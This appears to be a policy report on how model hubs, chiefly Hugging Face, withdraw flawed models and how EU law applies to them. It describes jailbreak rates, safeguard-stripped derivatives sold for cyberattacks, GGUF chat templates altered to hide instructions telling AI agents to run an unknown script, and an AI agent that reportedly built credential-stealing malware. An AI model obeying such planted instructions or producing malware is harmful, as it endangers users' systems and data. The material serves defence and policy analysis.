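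Outside pressure may have contributed to the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) is an essay by AI safety specialists who had been asking Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, why they hosted the model. The specialists wrote that the removal was "seemingly in response" to their questions. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which didn't answer.

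Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads in the month before its removal, making it the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. If Runway's explanation is accurate, the company was no longer maintaining the model at that time.

### Missing files and the mirrors that replaced them

People who had saved the model could keep using it, but software that requested it from Runway's address got a 404 error, meaning the page was missing. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, was trying to train a customised model with Automatic1111, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. The user took the error for a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face to reset their access. Someone else explained that the repository no longer existed and suggested using a copy.

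On another Hugging Face page, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a warning for users of ControlNet, a set of add-ons for controlling the layout of generated images. ControlNet needs the base model, so removing that model can break software whose own files are still online. Xinference's *stable-diffusion-v1.5* documentation still gives Runway's old address as the model's identifier.

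The main replacement is a mirror on Hugging Face, under an account named after the model. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page shows that the account has one member, who last updated the mirror on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the original. In November 2025 the mirror had 2.36 million downloads in a month. The account's copy of a related model, which fills in missing parts of an image, had another 476,000.

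The mirror kept Runway's documentation and marked its own changes. Its card, copied in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, warns that the original is deprecated and that the mirror is not affiliated with Runway. Comfy-Org, which develops another popular image program, archived a copy for people who still need the model. The card in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes the model as several generations out of date and gives a file hash that matches the original.

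Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence, like WizardLM-2's, allowed others to redistribute the model. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, saved before the removal, lists the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids certain uses, including exploiting or harming children, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. The licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. That could have helped Runway distribute a repair, but Runway removed the model without offering a corrected version.

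Nobody appears to have published a current count of Stable Diffusion 1.5's derivatives. In August 2024, Civitai alone hosted hundreds of them, along with the original. The removal makes them harder to count because older derivatives may list Runway's missing repository as their parent, while newer ones list a mirror. One recent conversion on Hugging Face lists the mirror as its source. Anyone running a database to warn users about the base model would have to treat both addresses as the same model.

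### Who could withdraw the models, and what users learned

Microsoft and Runway each controlled the official repository, so they could delete it without asking anyone. Neither could delete other people's copies.

Runway's authority over Stable Diffusion 1.5 had once been in doubt. After the model's release, Hugging Face received a takedown request over a possible claim by Stability AI. In a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the repository as having disputed rights and asked both sides to explain their positions publicly. By 2024 Stability AI was emphasising that it had not released or maintained version 1.5. Although it had paid for the computing, a researcher with a flaw to report could not have expected it to take responsibility.

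Microsoft's researchers gave users a clearer explanation than Runway did. Within a day, they said what had gone wrong and what they would do next, though they don't seem to have done it. Runway gave its explanation to journalists, while people who requested the model saw only an error. The two posts by affected users suggest that some learned of the removal when their software stopped working.

The WizardLM team's apology explained the withdrawal clearly, but it was separate from the model card, so people who copied the card did not copy the apology. Runway gave less of an explanation, but the Stable Diffusion mirror carries a deprecation warning, so its users are better informed about the model's status than WizardLM-2's users.

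Both withdrawals also made it harder to get help. Runway's repository had 214 discussion threads, where users could have found answers to old problems. A new safety report about either model would now go to someone who uploaded a copy and may be unable to retrain it. A great many programs now depend on the Stable Diffusion mirror, which is run by someone who did not develop the model. If that person deletes the mirror, the programs will stop working again, and if the account disappears, a stranger might be able to take its name.

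### Whether withdrawal reduces use

The strongest evidence that withdrawal reduces use is the fall in Stable Diffusion 1.5 downloads. The WizardLM-2 figures show the opposite trend.

| Copy | Date | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway's repository | August 2024 | More than 6 million in a month |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, main mirror | November 2025 | 2.36 million in a month |
| WizardLM-2, Ollama | About January 2025 | 308,300 in total |
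| WizardLM-2, Ollama | About May 2025 | 364,600 in total |
| WizardLM-2, Ollama | April 2026 | 615,400 in total |

Monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its main address fell by about 60%. Some of that demand probably moved to other copies, and some users would have switched to newer image generators anyway. All the counts can include automated downloads. Withdrawal probably discouraged some new users, but it is impossible to separate its effect from that of the model's age.

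WizardLM-2's download total on Ollama grew by roughly 14,000 a month in early 2025 and 23,000 a month over the following year. The official release lasted only hours, too short to give a normal download rate for comparison. At the time, OctoAI thought the withdrawal had increased interest because people on Reddit assumed the model was toxic and wanted to try it. Later users may have wanted it for its abilities, or found it in Ollama's library without knowing its history.

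Download counts also leave out the users who matter most for safety. Offenders who already have Stable Diffusion 1.5 can use their own copy and exchange altered versions privately. Thorn reported in November 2024 that derivatives of the model were still the most popular way to generate child abuse images in dark-web communities. Much of its evidence probably dates from before Runway removed the model, so it can't be used to measure the removal's effect, but it shows why removing one repository would be unlikely to stop committed offenders.

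Withdrawal works much better when a company runs the model for its users. According to DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, the host replaced the model with a newer one because of low usage and now redirects requests. Customers' programs still work, but they can no longer reach the old model through DeepInfra. A host could do the same for safety reasons.

### The case for withdrawing a model anyway

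One objection to withdrawal is that the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most likely to keep a copy. Ordinary users lose the official source, and the files reappear elsewhere within days. Models can also reappear after a hub removes them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users moved those 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them.

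But a new user may reasonably take an official repository as a sign that the publisher considers the model fit for use. Removing the repository ends that endorsement, provided people know about the removal. It can also deter people who would have tried the model out of curiosity but won't search for a copy. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the IEEE Spectrum essay gives another reason for removal, which doesn't depend on how many people stop using the model. It argues that even harmless use of a model trained on abuse images victimises the children in them again.

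Runway no longer supplies Stable Diffusion 1.5 from that repository, so some legal responsibility for new downloads shifts to the people who upload copies and the sites that host them. The licences allow those people to share the model but don't require any site to host it, so a hub could refuse a mirror without breaching the licence. The IEEE Spectrum essay recommends that hubs refuse to host models trained on abuse images unless someone has rebuilt them without those images.

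On this evidence, withdrawing a model is worthwhile when it is dangerous enough that its publisher would not release it today. But deleting the whole repository is a poor way to withdraw it. The publisher could remove the weights and leave the model card online, with the reason for the withdrawal, the hashes of the removed files and a suitable replacement. Software that requested the weights would still fail, but its users could find out why at the same address.

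The WizardLM team could have helped existing users without releasing the model again by publishing the results of its toxicity test. If the model had failed, Ollama and the other hosts would have had a specific reason to remove their copies. If it had passed, the hundreds of thousands of people who downloaded it later would have known that the problem was a missed procedure and not a known danger in the model.

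## What Hugging Face removes, and what stays up

The publishers of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 deleted them from their official addresses. A hub can also take a model down itself, even if the uploader never responds. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online. In November it disabled five malicious models within about two days of a researcher finding them. The hypothetical chat model with 40,000 monthly downloads resembles neither case, because its uploader never meant it to do harm.

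### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy lets the company act immediately against a category it calls "Restricted Content". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, keeps a record titled *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It contains the version dated 10 April 2025, which was online in August 2026.

Hugging Face can remove a repository for what it contains. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the grounds include sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without a person's consent, private information published without permission, and material that infringes intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* also lists malicious code and abuses of the site, such as mining cryptocurrency on it or faking likes.

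Other grounds for removal depend on the content's intended purpose. The policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). A general chat model that writes malicious code after enough persuasion wasn't designed for that, so it doesn't obviously break this rule.

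GitHub has a similar test for AI tools that people could use to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people who haven't consented. It bans projects that are designed for these uses or encourage them, and judges each project in context, including how its owner configured and marketed it.

### Whether being easy to jailbreak is enough

No ground in Hugging Face's policy appears to cover a model merely because it is easy to jailbreak, but two clauses come close.

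The first requires users to take appropriate steps, before uploading a model, to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This clause concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, so an uploader might break it if fine-tuning removed the model's refusals on these subjects and they never tested for that. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as applying to Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. It also covers only these two kinds of output, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for fraud would fall outside it.

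The second clause is much broader. Hugging Face may moderate other types of content as machine learning advances, according to the text ConductAtlas quotes. The company could use this clause to remove the chat model, but the researcher who reports the jailbreak could not cite it as a rule the model has broken.

A rule against models that are easy to jailbreak would be hard to apply because so many models are. All eight models in Cisco's test failed at least a quarter of the conversations designed to get past their safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a base model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A hub that enforced such a rule consistently would have to remove a large share of its chat models, including official releases from major companies.

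A narrower rule could apply only to derivatives that are much easier to jailbreak than their base models. This would target damage done by fine-tuning, but someone would have to test both models. Because safety scores can change with the random seed or the temperature setting, a hub would need to find a large gap between the two models' scores before it could fairly blame the uploader.

### From a report to a decision

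Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the person chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. A report about a comment instead goes to Hugging Face's moderation team for review.

The report button is therefore no more private than the model's discussion page. Reports must also follow the content policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Reports are subject to Content Policy*, so a report that quoted the model's harmful answers might break it. The researcher could instead describe the kind of harm and offer to send the details privately.

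The possible responses to a report run from a request for changes to the suspension of the uploader's account, as ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* sets out. An older text by Hugging Face on moderating models describes further steps, such as asking the uploader to make a model private or putting conditions on access to it. They would have different effects on a model whose uploader has gone:

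| Measure | What it does | Effect on an abandoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the uploader to change the model or make it private | Nothing, until the uploader acts | None |
| Lower its ranking | Fewer people come across the model | Programs that request it by name still get it |
| Show a warning | Visitors see a message before they reach the model card | Reaches people who open the page, but not programs |
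| Put conditions on access | Users must accept terms before downloading | Reaches new users, and may interrupt automatic downloads |
| Disable the repository | New downloads stop | Works without the uploader, but breaks software that needs the model |
| Suspend the account | The uploader can't publish | Little, since the uploader had already stopped |

Hugging Face's current warning is too general for a jailbreak. According to ConductAtlas, a contributor adds a tag marking the model as not for all audiences, and visitors must then click through a message to read the card. A shop would learn from this that the model may produce unsuitable material, but not that a jailbreak exists or that a filter could stop it.

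An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face, but an absent uploader won't, so an abandoned model is easier to remove than one with an active owner. If someone mistakenly reports a harmless abandoned model, only its users might defend it, in the public discussion.

### The GLM-5.3 derivative removed in October

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that its safeguards had been removed for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still had several other models on the site marketed as unrestricted. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

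The difference between those two models fits the policy's test of purpose, since only one had an offensive purpose in its name. But Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders, including another GLM-5.3 derivative, that were openly marketed for offensive cyber use and still online. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and not the rest. It may act mainly on models that somebody brings to its attention, but it has not confirmed this.

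In July, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, about 0.2% of its public models, had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count relies on uploaders' labels, so it leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident or whose makers didn't advertise the change. A label also doesn't prove that the model complies with every request.

These uploaders intended the behaviour, so asking them for a fix is pointless, even though some are still active. The uploader of the removed model had updated another model within days of Stokel-Walker's article. The debate is about whether the hub should distribute such models.

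Critics say the collection makes misuse too easy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called it "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He acknowledged that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic" and pointed out that open-weight models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones. That makes the old comparison with harmless hobby projects less convincing. In tests by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker cites, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

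Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing safeguards, replied that the change only "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't show what its user will ask. Some users are legitimate, such as professional security testers, who need answers that many aligned models refuse to give. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn".

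Weidmann's argument is a good reason not to ban every model with reduced refusals. It is weaker when the uploader recommends the model for attacks, because the uploader has given it that purpose. Removal can't stop an expert, but Woodward's point about distribution still holds because many people who could misuse a finished model could not have made it.

Even so, an uploader can easily get around a test based on marketing by deleting a few words from the model's name and publishing the same weights. The new name might deter some people searching for an attack tool, but the model would be just as dangerous to anyone who found it.

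### The five malicious models found in November

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones. The five came from two accounts and offered models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp and similar programs load.

A GGUF file usually contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In two of the models, the attacker had hidden a Windows trojan in the file and altered the template so that the model's replies would prompt users to run a command that released it. The trojan could steal saved passwords and record what people typed.

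The other three files held no trojan, but their templates contained a hidden instruction telling AI agents to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Unlike a malicious pickle file, these files could not infect a computer just by being opened. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that in the first group a person had to run the command, and in the second an agent had to obey the instruction and have permission to carry it out.

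By 27 November, people and programs had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 of those downloads to one model. Düzgün notes that the download count is not a count of people, although his title uses the word "victims", and the number of infected computers is unknown.

All five models were still online when he published his findings that day. A day later, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. By then the download count had reached 2,807, which was 379 higher than the figure in most headlines.

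The attacker behind the trojan uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates, then changed the templates on 26 November. People who downloaded the models before that change have the trojan on their disks without the instruction meant to release it. A hub has to check later changes to templates as well as new uploads, because checking only new uploads would have missed this attack.

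The trojan was in the files from the start, but Hugging Face's virus scan may never have examined them. According to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation, the scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. Many quantised language models are larger than that, including all twelve versions in the Mistral repository described earlier.

### Why malware gets a quicker answer

Hugging Face had acted even faster two days before Düzgün's scan. The security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole login details, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

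Decisions like these are fairly easy once somebody has found the malware. The policy bans malicious code outright, and a moderator can examine the evidence in the file without running the model. Few people would argue that a hidden password stealer has legitimate uses. It is also easy to make a clean version with a free tool Düzgün published, which rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden parts and leaves the weights unchanged, although KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to inspect its code before using it.

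A moderator reviewing a model that answers dangerous questions has to decide how much harm it could do, whether its uploader intended that harm, and whether its legitimate uses outweigh the danger. People who agree on the facts can still reach different decisions. The chat model would be even harder to judge, because the evidence is a success rate from repeated tests and nobody intended the result.

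The three models that targeted AI agents fall between these cases. As with a jailbreak, the harm they could do depended on how a model responded to text. But the attacker had put that text, an order to secretly run an unknown script, in the template. Hugging Face could judge its purpose by reading it, without testing the model. A jailbreak comes from the user, so the chat model's files contain no such text.

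Even when Hugging Face decides quickly to remove a repository, it may already have been downloaded many times. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and had become one of the most popular on the site. Hugging Face removed it, but its download counter had already passed 200,000, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Outsiders made all three of these discoveries, so how long a malicious model stays online depends largely on when an outsider happens to find it.

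Clear rules about content don't guarantee removal either. The policy forbids sexual content made without consent. Yet in July 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) covered an investigation that found many models on the site that generate such content.

### Copies that removal doesn't reach

Disabling the five malicious models didn't affect other hosts or the copies people had already downloaded. On 29 November KIberblick found that Ollama's library still offered one of the models aimed at AI agents, with 173 downloads. The site's journalists identified the model without downloading it. They requested its list of files from Ollama and found that the hash matched the one Düzgün had published.

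Ollama could have made the same comparison as soon as the hash became public. Hubs could do this routinely if they shared the hashes of files they disable. The method would work well for exact copies of a removed model, but not for altered ones.

Lists of removed models have already helped outsiders. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after it changed its rules in May 2025. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a spreadsheet of the deleted models, and 404 Media used it to find copies that users had moved to Hugging Face.

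There is no public sign that Hugging Face told anyone who had downloaded the malicious models. The warnings came from the press and from the people who found the models. HiddenLayer wrote instructions for anyone who had run the fake OpenAI release. KIberblick told readers to search their computers, servers and internal model stores by hash, stop using any match, and keep it as possible evidence.

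Hugging Face could not have reached people who downloaded the models without an account. If it required users to accept conditions before downloading, it would know which accounts had done so and could reach more users. For the chat model, this might be a better response than disabling it. New users would have to read a warning about the jailbreak before downloading, and Hugging Face could contact them later if somebody published a repair. The requirement would not help people who downloaded the model in the previous 18 months.

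If Hugging Face did disable the chat model, it should keep the model card online with a warning, as a publisher should when withdrawing a model.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires of a hub

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates companies that store and share information for their users, including model hubs, and Hugging Face's policy refers to the Act. According to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, an uploader who is still unsatisfied after complaining may go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith.

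Article 16 of the Act sets out the "notice and action" duties. A hosting company must give people an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. The notice should give the exact location of the content and explain why it is illegal. The company must confirm receipt of the notice, decide on it in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the decision.

Hugging Face doesn't have to remove everything that people report. But if a notice makes it clear, without a detailed legal examination, that content is illegal, the company counts as knowing about it and can become liable if it doesn't act promptly. Article 17 requires the company to give the uploader reasons when it removes content, disables it or makes it less visible.

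These duties work well for malware and child abuse material, because both are plainly illegal. They help much less with the chat model. A jailbreak may produce text that would be illegal to publish, but that doesn't obviously make the weights illegal. The researcher, who has had no answer from the uploader, could send Hugging Face a notice and would be entitled to a response. But Hugging Face could respond that the model breaks no law and leave it online.

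The Act also does little for people who have already downloaded the model. Articles 16 and 17 would require Hugging Face to send its decision to the researcher and its reasons to the absent uploader, but not to tell them. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users upload, so Hugging Face would not have to search for other copies on its own initiative.

When an online marketplace learns that a trader sold an illegal product through it, Article 32 requires it to inform the consumers who bought the product in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. This duty doesn't cover most models on a hub, because a free download from a hobbyist isn't a purchase from a trader. Lawmakers could write a similar duty for hubs, but it would help only where the hub had contact details.

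### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA did not own Hugging Face at the time of the October and November removals. It announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, but the deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that NVIDIA still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. Stokel-Walker's article refers to the purchase as if it had already happened.

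The deal also needs regulatory approval. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that in October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI.

NVIDIA has announced no change to what Hugging Face removes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in his statement on the deal that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA's hardware. He mentioned safety once, listing it with model evaluation among the things that NVIDIA's engineering could help improve. NVIDIA's filing to investors also warns that governments might restrict open models in ways that affect the platform, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

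The promise of openness could make NVIDIA reluctant to remove models for anything short of a clear violation. More help with evaluation could have a greater effect on abandoned models if NVIDIA used it to test the most downloaded derivatives and post the results on their pages, but the company has not said it will. NVIDIA has argued that CVE IDs should be assigned to frameworks and applications, not to models, but as the hub's owner it could warn people about a flawed model without giving the flaw an ID.

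## The EU rules on components that nobody maintains

The Digital Services Act requires Hugging Face to answer a notice about the hypothetical chat model, but it doesn't require anyone to repair the model. The Cyber Resilience Act makes sellers responsible for the security of the components in their products, including free ones whose authors have disappeared. The AI Act regulates the developers of large models, and a new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. These three laws can protect the customers of a company that builds the chat model into its product, but they do very little for someone who downloads it to use at home.

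### What a company owes for a component it didn't make

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if someone supplies it in the course of business. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Suppose a company builds the chat model into an assistant app that customers install on their own computers, and first sells it in January 2028. The company is the app's manufacturer under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026 applies this term to anyone who assembles components into a new product under their own name, even if they bought or adapted the components.

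Article 13 requires the company to check that third-party components don't compromise the app's security. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, list four possible checks. A company should use one or more of them, depending on the risk. The chat model would do badly on most:

| Check | Likely result for the chat model |
|---|---|
| Does the component have a CE marking, its maker's declaration that it meets EU rules? | No |
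| Does it receive regular security updates? | None for at least 18 months |
| Does a public vulnerability database list a flaw in it? | Probably not, since jailbreaks rarely get an entry |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | Unknown until the company runs them |

The Act doesn't ban unmaintained components, so the company can still use the model. But it would have to rely mainly on its own tests, because an empty database entry is poor evidence that a model is safe.

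The company must also handle vulnerabilities in the app and its components throughout a support period of at least five years. For an app first sold in January 2028, that would run until January 2033 or later. The period can be shorter if people are likely to stop using the product sooner. A company might argue that AI apps go out of date quickly, but people still download Stable Diffusion 1.5 and TheBloke's files, which is evidence against assuming this. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

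If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to report the flaw to whoever makes or maintains the component, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any code it has written to fix it. The chat model has no maintainer, so there is nobody to receive the report or the code. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft published in March, exempted companies from reporting a flaw when the component no longer has a maintainer. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final version contains the same exemption. The company must still deal with the flaw in its own product to protect its customers.

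The exemption is reasonable, because a message to an abandoned account helps nobody. But Article 13(6) doesn't name anyone to notify instead, such as the hub, the base model's developer or other companies that use the model. The company could retrain the chat model and send the new weights only to its customers. Annex I of the Act does require the company to publish information about a vulnerability after releasing an update, but other users would learn of the flaw that way only if the notice identified the model and they happened to see it.

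The company doesn't have to retrain anything if another remedy works. The European Commission's draft allowed a manufacturer to mitigate a component's flaw in other suitable ways, which could include adding a filter or switching to a different model. A security update normally doesn't make the app a new product that needs a fresh assessment. Addleshaw Goddard says exceptions include an update that materially changes where data goes in a way the company's original risk assessment did not foresee. A filter that runs inside the app should therefore not require a new assessment, but one that sends every conversation to another company's server might.

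### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

The reporting duties in Article 14 began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Jones Day (2026) notes that they also cover products placed on the market before December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or learns of a severe security incident, it must report this to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

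If the app company learns at 10 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send an early warning by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Thursday. If it has a filter ready the following Monday, its final report is due within two weeks of that day. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), ENISA's reporting platform doesn't record when a company learned of an exploited vulnerability. The company would therefore need its own records to show that it reported on time.

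The company must also inform the affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team may warn them instead. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company must still report attacks and inform users after the support period ends, even though it no longer has to fix vulnerabilities.

If criminals exploit a flaw in the chat model in a competitor's app, the company has to report it only if they have also exploited the flaw in its own product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in a system without the owner's permission. Jailbreaking a copy on one's own laptop would not count, because the person doing it owns the system.

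The researcher who found the jailbreak can report it voluntarily under Article 15, which lets anyone report a vulnerability in a product to a response team or to ENISA. If the vulnerability is being actively exploited, the team must inform the manufacturer. This would work for the app, whose maker is known, but not for the chat model on the hub. ENISA adds reported vulnerabilities to the European vulnerability database only once a remedy is available and the manufacturer agrees. An abandoned model is unlikely to meet either condition.

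### The unpaid uploader, the steward and the hub

The chat model's uploader almost certainly has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a private person who gives software away without making money from it is not supplying it commercially. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, adds that a private person's free version is outside the Act even if they also sell a paid one.

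Donations rarely change this. The Act's recitals treat donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of business, but the guidance is more lenient. According to Orrick, a donation link isn't evidence of a profit motive even if donations exceed costs. That changes if people effectively have to donate to get the software or some of its functions. The European Commission's draft explained that outside funding doesn't make free software commercial. TheBloke offered his conversions to everyone for free, so he would probably be outside the Act too, despite his donations and grant.

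The Act has a category between private volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it takes part in development, report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Unlike a manufacturer, it has no duty to support the product for five years. A private person can't be a steward, so this category doesn't cover the uploader.

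Hugging Face is probably not the chat model's steward either. The recitals include hosting as a form of support, but a steward must also keep the particular product viable, and Hugging Face only stores this one. The recitals also state that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. Hugging Face might have more duties for libraries it develops itself, such as Transformers.

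A company that publishes a base model is harder to classify. The Act counts software as open source only if its source code is public and its licence lets everyone freely use, modify and redistribute it. Some popular open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, and their developers may not publish the training code or data. If these models don't qualify, their developers can't rely on the Act's special treatment of open-source software. A company that releases such a model for free to promote its paid services might then be a manufacturer, if weights count as software.

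### Whether weights are software and a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The Act defines software as computer code that forms part of an electronic information system, and none of its definitions mentions model weights. In its draft, the European Commission explained that computer code generally means either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code written in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. On a literal reading, the chat model's weights are therefore not software. They would not be a component either, because the Act defines a component as software or hardware.

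The Act can also plausibly be read as covering model weights. An assistant app can't answer a question without its weights, and it would be odd if the Act covered every part of the app except the one that produces the answers. Some model files also contain code, such as the chat templates that attackers altered in the malicious GGUF files.

Whether weights count as software matters less to the app company than to someone who sells only weights, or to a base developer that publishes nothing else. The app is certainly software, and the company is responsible for the security of the whole product. It would be hard for the company to argue that a weakness in the app isn't its problem because it comes from the weights rather than the code.

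The EU rules define a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a "cyber threat" can exploit, which is broader than the first half of the CVE Program's definition. An earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect information systems, their users or "other persons". A jailbreak that makes the app reveal somebody's private data clearly fits.

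As under the CVE rules, a jailbreak that only produces instructions for a crime is a borderline case. Those instructions could harm other people, which fits the Act's wording. But the Act defines a security incident in terms of the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data or functions, so a court could reasonably decide that a cybersecurity law doesn't cover harmful text.

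The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, give some support for a wider reading. Article 15 of the AI Act treats inputs designed to make a model err as a cybersecurity matter for these systems. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a high-risk product meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes sense only if the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules can cover attacks on a model's behaviour. An ordinary assistant app isn't high-risk, though, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. Orrick reports that the Commission may address the relationship between the two Acts in future guidance.

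An entry in a vulnerability database could have legal consequences in the EU. Manufacturers must not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to their risk assessment. The European Commission's draft treated a vulnerability as known once it appears in the CVE list or the European database. If a CVE Numbering Authority assigned an ID to the chat model's jailbreak, a company planning to sell an app based on the model would have to investigate the jailbreak and could not claim to be unaware of it.

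### The AI Act's threshold for fine-tuned models

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties on the "providers" of general-purpose AI models, the people or companies that develop such models and release them under their own names. Someone who fine-tunes a model could become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed that this happens if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

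A common estimate of training computation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Suppose the chat model's base has 7 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The uploader then fine-tuned all the weights on three passes through 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, for a total of 15 million tokens.

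| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | |
| One third of that, the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| A large company's fine-tune | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| The uploader's fine-tune | 15 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0003% |

The uploader would need over 300,000 times as much training computation to become a provider. Few hobbyists know how much computation their base model took, so the guidelines offer a substitute threshold. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The uploader would still need more than 50,000 times as much computation to reach it. Making a quantised copy usually involves no training.

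The threshold spares hobbyists from rules written for large developers, but it is a poor measure of danger. Wang and colleagues weakened the refusals of several models with only 9,000 training examples per task. Someone who deliberately removes all of a model's safeguards may also use too little computation to come near the threshold. Even above the threshold, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the additional training and its data.

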